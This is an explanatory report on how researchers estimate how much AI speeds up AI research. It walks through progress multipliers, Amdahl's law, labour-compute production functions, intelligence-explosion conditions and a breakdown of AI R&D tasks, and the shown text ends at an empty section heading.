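# Estimating How Much AI Speeds Up AI Research

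## What the progress multiplier measures

AI companies use their existing AI systems to help build the next ones. The progress multiplier is an estimate of how many times faster AI software improves when AI does part of the research than it would if human researchers did all of it with the same computing power. A multiplier of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a multiplier of 2 means that a company makes in one year the progress that would take human researchers alone two. No leading company repeats its research without AI for comparison, so researchers can't measure the multiplier directly and instead infer it from experiments, surveys, company records and economic models. They often disagree, partly because "AI makes us three times faster" can refer to several quantities.

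### How AI research proceeds

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it on large amounts of data, which takes a great deal of computation ("compute"). *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the work of improving models into selecting experiments (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and implementing them (writing the code, running it, monitoring the run). In the typical month it describes, several teams share the compute available for experiments. Each team does one small training run a week and uses miniature runs in between to find bugs in its code. Ideas that look good in miniature are tested in a small run, those that still look good are tested in larger ones, and a few are used in the main training run that produces the next model. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another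 team's experiments.

Experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6% of that. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and models that the companies never released. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that the main training run takes most of the compute, so if anything they understated the share spent on experiments. Coding faster does not give a researcher more chips, and many of the arguments about the multiplier concern this limit.

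The research yields algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of training compute. The research group Epoch AI measures it as the fall in the compute needed to reach the same capability. Multiplying the efficiency gain by the training compute gives effective compute, which captures progress from both better algorithms and more compute. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. In a 2025 forecasting survey, the evaluation organisation METR defined this rise more carefully by comparing an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one. The rise is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the earlier model's compute to match the later one with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to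 the larger scale.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and published estimates range from 1.1 to 300. Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms in the narrow sense. Some of it also seems to depend on scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. This makes it hard to separate the effects of software and hardware, because some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using a few old ideas in larger training runs.

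### The comparison with human-only research

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by imagining two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress as it normally would and one that is not allowed to. Neither version may scale up its compute significantly. If the version without AI needs *N* weeks to make the progress the version with AI makes in one week, the multiplier is *N*.

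The definition needs some further rules, which its inventors admit are inelegant. The company without AI may still generate synthetic data with AI models and run experiments on them, since human researchers already did both, but no AI may propose ideas, set priorities or write the experimental code. This ban covers only AI systems from after 2024, so the baseline allows for a little help from older ones. The comparison uses a human workforce projected from past hiring trends, not the company's actual headcount. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, because the human-only version would progress more slowly and the same AI would seem to contribute more.

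The multiplier also describes speed at a given moment and doesn't account for good ideas becoming harder to find. A company with a multiplier of 3 makes three times as much progress as its researchers could have made without AI from the same starting point, but it can still make less progress each year than the year before.

### From a faster task to faster progress

Five quantities lie between a programmer's impression of speed and the pace at which AI systems improve.

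| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Speedup on one task | The time a person needs for the task without AI, divided by the time with it |
| Coding uplift | The factor by which AI raises the code produced per hour spent on coding |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which researchers would have to work faster at everything, without AI, to match their output with AI |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than with humans alone and the same compute |
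| Pace of overall capability gain | The growth of effective compute, from better algorithms and larger training runs together |

In an imaginary laboratory, researchers work 40 hours a week and spend 20 of them on code. One researcher uses AI to write a data-cleaning script in half an hour instead of five hours, a tenfold speedup on that task. But people use AI on the tasks where it helps most, and they take on new tasks because AI has made them quick. METR (2026) uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that someone does only because it now takes so little time. The coding uplift across all the laboratory's coding, including the parts where AI helps less and the time people spend checking its output, is therefore lower than tenfold. Suppose it is 3.

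The 20 hours of coding then shrink to a little under 7, so the old week's work fits into about 27 hours, a speedup of 1.5. If the researchers still code for 20 hours, they do in a week what would once have taken 80 hours, a speedup of 2. The gain in the value of their work should fall between those two figures. METR showed this with a simpler case, in which an engineer who splits the day between documents and code changes, and whose code changes become twice as fast, gains between 33% and 50%. For this laboratory, 1.6 is a reasonable figure, assuming extra code is worth less when planning and analysis have not kept up. Survey responses show a similar gap between speed and value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 depending on the wording.

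So the researcher uplift is 1.6. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research on a claim about one of Anthropic's models, has a useful test for this quantity. Suppose a company had to choose between keeping its AI and having every employee work *X* times faster without AI at everything, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the value of *X* at which the company would have no preference.

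Researchers who work 1.6 times as fast with the same chips have less compute for each idea they want to test. They can wait for experiments to finish, run smaller ones or choose more carefully, but none of these fully makes up for the shortage. With Redwood Research's weights for labour and compute, an uplift of 1.6 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.3. These weights are guesses, and others that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible give multipliers between 1.15 and 1.4.

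Overall progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because AI systems also improve when developers train them with more compute, and faster research does not directly speed up the growth in compute. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which means the laboratory's overall pace rises by a factor of 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half to training compute, which would make the factor 1.15.

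An engineer at this laboratory can therefore report coding three times faster while a research director puts algorithmic progress at 1.3 times its human-only rate, and both can be right. The gap between these measures widens as the speedups grow. In Greenblatt's example, a researcher uplift of 4 gives about 2.15 for algorithmic progress and 1.75 for overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that even if coding became 100 times faster, research would go only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

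### Faster workers and more workers

Researcher uplift measures serial speed, which means everyone does the same things in less time. AI can also act as parallel labour, which is more like hiring. Greenblatt measures parallel labour by asking how many times larger the company would have to be to be as productive without AI, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the current staff. A given factor of parallel labour is worth much less than the same factor of serial speed because the steps of a research project depend on one another. For example, a new person cannot start the fifth step until someone has understood the result of the fourth.

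Kokotajlo and Lifland informally estimate that if every researcher worked 30 times faster on the same compute, algorithmic progress would be about 7 times faster. Adding 30 times as many workers would speed it up by a further factor of only about 3, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 6. The extra workers would watch experiments and stop unpromising ones early, check designs for flaws, and pursue research that needs little compute. Few people in the field would dispute that the faster work would help more than the extra workers.

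Reports of how much work AI does are easy to misread for this reason. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of effort for every workday of human labour, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). This figure counts added labour and does not mean that research at OpenAI ran three or four times faster. An agent's day may be worth far less than a researcher's, much of the work happens in parallel, and OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

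### Counterfactual and observed acceleration

Observed acceleration, by contrast, is the current rate of capability gain divided by an earlier rate, whatever the cause of the change. METR's forecasting survey used a measure of this kind for its question about the chance of a threefold acceleration. The acceleration would count as having happened if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A surge in spending on chips could in principle meet that criterion without any help from AI.

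The two measures can differ in either direction. The imaginary laboratory has a multiplier of 1.3, but if its training runs stop growing and its remaining ideas are harder, an outsider who plots its models' scores may see no acceleration, or even a slowdown. Conversely, a laboratory that doubles its chips and staff may speed up a lot while its multiplier stays near 1.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, used to calibrate its forecasting model by treating today's observed rate of progress as approximately the rate humans would achieve alone. This worked well enough while AI contributed almost nothing. By 2026 the group judged that AI was speeding research up noticeably, so it dropped the approximation. Keeping it would have made the model predict future milestones too early.

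### Why the number matters

Forecasts of "takeoff", the period in which AI systems that can do AI research might improve very quickly, depend heavily on the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long humans alone would need to get from one level of AI capability to the next, then shorten that time according to the multiplier they expect along the way. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also use the initial speedup of software progress from automated research as an input. When the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier *AI 2027* model, the forecast date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, in large part because the new model assumed smaller speedups before that point. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe that the true researcher uplift at Anthropic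 was 4, his median estimate of the time until full automation of coding would fall from four years to about 1.3 years.

AI companies have also written speedups into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability. For AI self-improvement, one indicator of that level is a fivefold speedup in producing a new generation of models. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold is too permissive, and that nobody could tell when a model had crossed it without a working definition of a "generational improvement".

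Anthropic set its own threshold at a doubling, but its original wording could refer to either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. After readers pointed this out, Anthropic (2026) amended the policy in April 2026 and confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. By Redwood Research's figures, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace of progress by only about 30%, and doubling that pace would require making researchers about 5.3 times as productive.

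## How faster researchers translate into faster progress

In the imaginary laboratory, a coding uplift of 3 became a researcher uplift of 1.6 and then a progress multiplier of 1.3. The number shrinks at each step because AI speeds up only one part of research. Economists and computer scientists have several formulas for this effect. They give similar answers for small speedups, but for large ones their upper limits range from just above 2 to no limit.

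### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes $S$ times faster, where

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the other half. A job that took ten hours now takes five and a half, so the speedup is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the job would still take five hours, so the speedup can't exceed 2.

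The formula assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. Researchers usually have some freedom to change the mix. When code becomes cheap, they can build an idea to see whether it works instead of debating it, or run five versions of an analysis instead of choosing one. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, models this with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is roughly the percentage by which researchers increase their coding, relative to their other work, when the relative cost of coding falls by 1%. If they divide their time so as to get the most research done, their uplift is

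$$U = \left[p\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-p)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and a tenfold speedup on half the work gives an overall speedup of 1.8. The overall speedup rises to 2.3 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, 3.2 when $\sigma$ is 1 (where the formula becomes $s^p$), and 5.5 when $\sigma$ is 2. However much that half is sped up, the overall speedup can't exceed 2 when $\sigma$ is 0 or 4 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. There is no limit once $\sigma$ reaches 1.

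The value of $\sigma$ also affects whether researchers spend more or less of their time coding. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, they cut coding from half of their week to about a quarter, since the extra code is of little use without more planning and analysis. When $\sigma$ is 2, they code for about 90% of the week. The imaginary laboratory's researcher uplift of 1.6 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and Kwa argues from Anthropic's reported code output that $\sigma$ at Anthropic is at least 0.5.

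### Task share, productivity and bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) extends this reasoning from two activities to a whole research field. In its model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and ordinary computers as well as AI. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and a parameter $\theta$ that represents the strength of bottlenecks. When $\theta$ is 1, the field's output is the simple average of its task outputs, so a huge gain on one task greatly increases the total. When $\theta$ is −1, output is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the weakest tasks. As $\theta$ falls further, output approaches that of the weakest task.

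Jones then asks what infinitely productive machines would achieve. With $\theta$ at −1, they multiply the pace of progress by

$$\frac{1}{\left[h(1-x)\right]^2}$$

where $x$ is the share of research spending that already goes to machines and $h$ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people must still do. Official statistics suggest that $x$ is about a third. If machines become infinitely good at what they already do but take over nothing else, progress goes 2.25 times faster. If they also take over a quarter of the human tasks, the figure is 4, and if they take over nine-tenths it is 225. These are optimistic cases, because many research machines aren't AI. If AI can perform only half of the machine tasks and the rest belong to things like telescopes and particle accelerators, the 2.25 falls to 1.44.

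Amdahl's law would give a factor of at most 1.5, compared with 2.25 in Jones's model. Both combine component speeds as a harmonic mean, but Jones's figure is higher because laboratories in his model can move money from tasks that have become cheap to the tasks that slow research down.

The share of human tasks that AI takes over therefore matters more than how much it raises machine productivity. To make progress ten times faster, AI that takes over 60% of tasks has to raise machine productivity about a hundredfold, while AI that takes over 80% has to raise it only tenfold. If AI takes over less than about half, no increase in productivity is enough.

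All of these figures depend on $\theta$. Jones cites earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated $\theta$ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below 0 in all of them and near −1 in the median field. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines. Jones also argues from history, noting that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

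Jones expects AI to help most in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and least where experiments take up much of the work. AI research has features of both, since its experiments are software but need chips to run. Some models of automated research omit this constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, lets the share of tasks that only humans can do shrink as the technology improves, but explicitly leaves out shortages of experiment compute.

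### Labour and experiment compute

A production function says how much output a given combination of inputs yields. The simplest one for AI research is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$F = L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

$F$ is research effort, which sets the pace of algorithmic progress at a given moment. $L$ is labour, $K$ is experiment compute, and $\alpha$ is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. Increasing labour by 1% raises research effort by about $\alpha$%, and doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort.

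Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sets $\alpha$ at 0.55, so research effort is labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same and researchers work $u$ times as fast, the progress multiplier is $u^{0.55}$. To double the rate of progress, $u$ must be $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5. Greenblatt also finds labour weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and these would require $u$ to be about 2.7 and 10 respectively. The formula is meant for changes of less than about thirtyfold and may fail beyond that.

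Budgets give another way to estimate $\alpha$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company buys inputs as efficiently as it can, each input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If $\alpha$ is a third, doubling progress takes an eightfold uplift. The eightfold figure is probably too pessimistic, because salaries buy more researchers, and multiplying the number of researchers by some factor helps less than multiplying their speed by the same factor.

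At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, partly to keep the model simple. Taken literally, this means that faster researchers don't speed up progress, so the multiplier is always 1.

### When compute sets a ceiling

In a Cobb-Douglas world, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function drops that assumption:

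$$F = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity $\sigma$ is now between labour and compute instead of between coding and other work, and $\rho$ is $\sigma$ rewritten to suit the formula. Cobb-Douglas is the case where $\sigma$ is 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and progress can't exceed $(1-\alpha)^{1/\rho}$ times its present pace, however good the researchers become. The table applies the formula with Greenblatt's weights, taking today's labour and compute as the starting point.

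| Elasticity σ | Multiplier at uplift 2 | Multiplier at uplift 4 | Multiplier at uplift 10 | Uplift needed for a multiplier of 2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.46 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.45 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 11 | 2.2 |

The rows barely differ at an uplift of 2, so if uplift is still around that level, the value of $\sigma$ has little effect on today's multiplier, and even a precise measurement of that multiplier would do little to show which row is right. The choice of row makes a large difference to forecasts of what much better AI could do. The ceilings are also sensitive to $\alpha$. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for the second row's elasticity, which is what the formula yields when labour and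 compute have roughly equal weight.

### Estimates from laboratory data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should buy enough of it that its share of the research budget grows. If the two are complements, that share should shrink, leaving more to spend on researchers.

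One estimate uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. It is based on how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and it puts $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58. That would make the two strong substitutes, with no ceiling on how much adding labour alone could speed up research.

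Their second version assumes that as models grow, experiments must grow too if they are to be informative about the next model. It therefore replaces compute as an input with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute used in its training runs. This version gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so adding labour without more experiments would bring no gain.

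The results differ depending on whether the input is compute or experiments, because the prices of the two moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment near the frontier became more expensive because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute is the input, they bought much more of it as its price fell, as they would if it were a substitute for researchers. But the same spending could also mean that companies paid more for experiments as the price rose because they couldn't do without them.

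Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in that year implies nearly the reverse, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of the total. An error in the size of the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant for a decade, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version because a fixed ratio holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and the regression is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

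The first version's headline figure is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. The estimate is 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since that is expensive, they suggest using AI workers as the labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomised compute budgets in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). No company has published such a test.

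### The bet against Amdahl's law

A common objection to *AI 2027* is that the scenario assumes Amdahl's law won't limit progress much. Its multipliers rise from 5, for AI that can do all the coding, to 2,000 for superintelligence. Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and that AI becomes superb at 190 of them but doesn't help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't go more than 100 times faster. Real research has many such activities, and some of them may be hard to notice until the other work has sped up.

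The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't apply to the later milestones as the scenario defines them. With an AI that does every research task at least as well as the best human, and 30 times as fast, no activity stays at its old speed. The objection is stronger before that point. If an AI has poor judgement about which experiments to run, running it 30 times as fast won't make its choices useful, and running thousands of copies may not either. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AI will take to master the last few activities, and how low the multiplier will stay until then.

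Amdahl's law also overstates the effect of a bottleneck that researchers can avoid. A company might have two equally productive lines of research, with AI that speeds up the first 30 times and doesn't help with the second. If the company needs both in equal measure, its research speeds up by a factor of 1.9. If either line alone can lead to better models, the company can move everyone to the first, and the speedup could approach 30 until the good ideas there start to run out. AI research is presumably somewhere between these two cases, since some improvements can substitute for each other (a more efficient architecture and better data both save compute) and others can't.

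Limits on compute are harder to work around. Faster researchers can get more out of each chip-hour by planning and supervising experiments more carefully, or by running smaller ones and extrapolating. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that AI is no better at extrapolating than people. If AI were much better, the same chips would in effect provide more near-frontier experiments, and a low $\sigma$ would start to limit progress later.

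Some evidence weighs against relying on small experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research at the University of Chicago suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. This fits the finding that the transformer's advantage over an older design was about four times larger in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues offer the more hopeful reading that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time, and might look for a different kind if the supply of chips stopped growing.

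History also makes a low $\sigma$ for raw compute hard to believe. Since the early 2010s, experiment compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than research staff has. If the two were strong complements, companies would by now have far more chips than their researchers could use, yet they keep buying more. This argument is much weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because training runs have also grown and that number may have changed little.

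A thought experiment bears on that version too. A company with OpenAI's chips, but with researchers who thought ten times more slowly, would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI does. It would be an odd coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the speed of present-day humans. A defender of the ceiling can reply that researchers at real companies already want more compute, whereas the slow thinkers would have more than they could use. That reply is coherent, but it assumes that today's laboratories are close to the point where more labour stops helping, and for a ceiling of 2 or 3 they would have to be very close.

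### Why a faster pace needs growing uplift

The formulas so far describe a single moment. Over time, research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Growth economists write this as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute for the same capability. The left-hand side is its rate of improvement, $F$ is research effort and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and lower if teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects new progress. If $\phi$ is below 1, as most evidence from other industries suggests, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement each year.

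Steady growth therefore needs growing effort. The return to research, $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be about 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.

Suppose a new AI model doubles a laboratory's research effort overnight and then never improves. Progress speeds up at first, but the laboratory uses up the good ideas faster, so the efficiency of its algorithms gradually goes back to tripling each year. The algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been, which puts the laboratory seven or eight months ahead of its old path. The progress multiplier is still 2, because humans starting from the same point without the model would now progress more slowly than they used to.

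For the laboratory's efficiency to keep growing at double the old rate, both it and research effort would have to rise ninefold each year instead of threefold. If hiring and new chips still supply a factor of 3, AI has to supply another factor of 3 every year. With Greenblatt's weights, researcher uplift would then have to grow more than sevenfold annually. Greenblatt's own figures describe only the immediate effect and leave out diminishing returns.

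AI could supply this growth itself if each model speeds up work on the next one by enough. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating after AI has fully replaced human researchers, with the stock of chips fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, $r$ has to be above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, $\alpha$ times $r$ has to be above 1. If labour and compute are complements, $\phi$ has to be above 1, which would mean that even a constant team of humans could make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

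Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. According to Ho and Whitfill, giving compute a weight of two-thirds cuts the effective return to about a third of that, which is below 1. With Greenblatt's higher weight for labour, the same range would run from about 0.7 to just over 1.

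Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that, with today's partly automated research, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Even if Anthropic's staff later became four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, the gain is only about 9% per point. Converting that fourfold uplift into research effort with Greenblatt's weights lowers the gain to about 5% per point.

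Both figures are averages over a period in which AI became more useful with each release, so the gain at the end of the period may be well above them. Progress could also speed up in spurts. AI might be much better at improving software whose performance it can easily check, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed, and progress then slows again unless AI has learned to improve something else.

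## Breaking AI research into activities

Amdahl's law and Jones's model both depend on how much of the work AI speeds up, so applying them requires a list of what AI researchers do. Official job descriptions are too vague for this. The US government's occupational database lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists, and one of them, solving problems that involve hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times.

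Epoch AI also rated how much of each task current AI does, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, which they acknowledge is quite subjective.

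### From choosing a question to sharing the result

Researchers start a project by choosing what to investigate. They read other people's work, form hypotheses and decide which ones to spend time and chips on. AI now supplies some of the ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

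Designing an experiment means turning the hypothesis into a test, with a comparison, a measure of success and a compute budget. It is hard to say how well AI does this. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments, or for setting the direction of a whole research programme, when they wrote *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025.

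AI does far more of the software work, which includes designing, writing, debugging and optimizing code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. The users came from many occupations, so these sessions are only indirect evidence about AI laboratories.

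Someone then has to run the experiment, which involves starting the job, watching for crashes and strange results, and restarting it when something breaks. Epoch AI's list also includes keeping large clusters of chips running. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that monitoring and similar chores are good targets for automation, because they take up a lot of researchers' time and developers can easily collect examples to train on. AI companies have published less about this work than about coding.

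Analysis means drawing a conclusion from the results and deciding what to try next. AI does much of the data processing, and developers use language models on a massive scale to grade other models' answers. Interpreting a failure is harder to delegate to AI, because when an agent reports that a new model design didn't work, the design may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake in the code.

Researchers also have to write up their findings, follow their colleagues' work and agree on who does what. Reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's messages to AI in Liao and colleagues' data, so AI helps with those tasks, though it probably helps less with reaching agreement.

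### How long each activity takes

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers about their work. They considered hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggested that these took little time compared with coding and debugging. Even senior researchers with management duties still did a lot of engineering.

The eight researchers disagreed about how much time automation would save. Owen described a test in which an AI system had to replace one component of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model briefly and measure the result. One researcher said that a system able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save hours or days in a project of several months. This second researcher added that the worst bugs produce wrong results without an error message, so a system that fixed only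 visible errors would leave the hardest debugging to people.

Two of the researchers predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, while another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Less than two years later, Claude was making most of the execution decisions in coding sessions, so the optimists were closer on what AI would be able to do. All eight expected engineering to be the main source of automation, and so far it has been. The 2024 division of time is therefore a poor guide to the present, because automating coding leaves planning and interpretation as a larger share of the work.

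A working document behind *AI 2027*, *Pseudocode for the model*, treats the activities as stages of a single experiment. It describes a simulation in which ten research teams choose from a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. The time that each experiment takes is

$$t = t_{\text{design}} + t_{\text{software}} + t_{\text{coding}} + m\,t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{analysis}}$$

The terms stand for designing the experiment, designing the software, programming, running the experiment and analysing the results. AI can speed up each of these activities except running the experiment. The factor $m$ starts at 1 and falls as monitoring improves, because a team that spots a hopeless run early can stop it.

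Suppose an experiment takes four weeks: half a week to design the experiment, half a week to design the software, one week to program it, a week and a half to run the experiment, and half a week to analyse the results. If programming becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 3.1 weeks. The team gains more than this suggests, because it can prepare one experiment while others run. Its own work on each experiment falls from 2.5 weeks to 1.6, so it completes about 1.6 times as many experiments in the same time.

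If AI makes all of the team's work ten times faster, the team runs only about 4.3 times as many experiments. The simulation lets each team run at most three experiments at once, and the team now spends most of its time waiting for them. If better monitoring halved the average run time, the team would run 7.5 times as many. The limit of three is a simplification and, according to the document, should probably rise over time.

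The simulation shows why how much a coding tool helps a team depends on how long the team's experiments run. But it isn't evidence of how much AI speeds up each stage, because the modellers entered those speedups by hand.

### Whether the remaining human work will hold progress back

Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about what happens as AI takes over more of these activities. Some expected a small boost, perhaps 20% at first, to grow to tenfold and then a hundredfold, because they thought faster research would soon overcome whatever was still hard to automate. In a less dramatic scenario, AI still takes over more of the work, but each improvement contributes too little to the next one, and capabilities level off early.

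Others expected some activities to resist automation. AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still had to devise research programmes and operate data centres. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people would limit the overall speedup and keep progress at a manageable pace. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which AI takes over existing tasks but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Research might then go very fast with people still central to it.

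The main disagreement is over whether the tasks AI has already taken over resemble the ones that remain. People who expect rapid progress point to the growing share of automated tasks. Sceptics reply that AI is taking over the tasks easiest to specify and check, and that the rest are "messy", meaning that the instructions are vague, the work depends on a lot of context or other people, or success is hard to measure. If the sceptics are right, quick progress on coding only means that these remaining tasks start to limit the pace of research sooner.

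Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle this in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side could blame a lack of general intelligence and the other a lack of good software tools. The 2026 usage data also fit both views, since both sides expected AI to take over engineering before research strategy.

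The workshop report orders the work of AI research from engineering to conducting experiments, then proposing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. It suggests tracking how long AI takes to advance through each stage, which may give some indication of when it will reach the last. It also suggests that companies could disclose how much compute they give to experiments that AI designed, which would show how far they trust its judgement.

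### An estimate based on scientists' tasks

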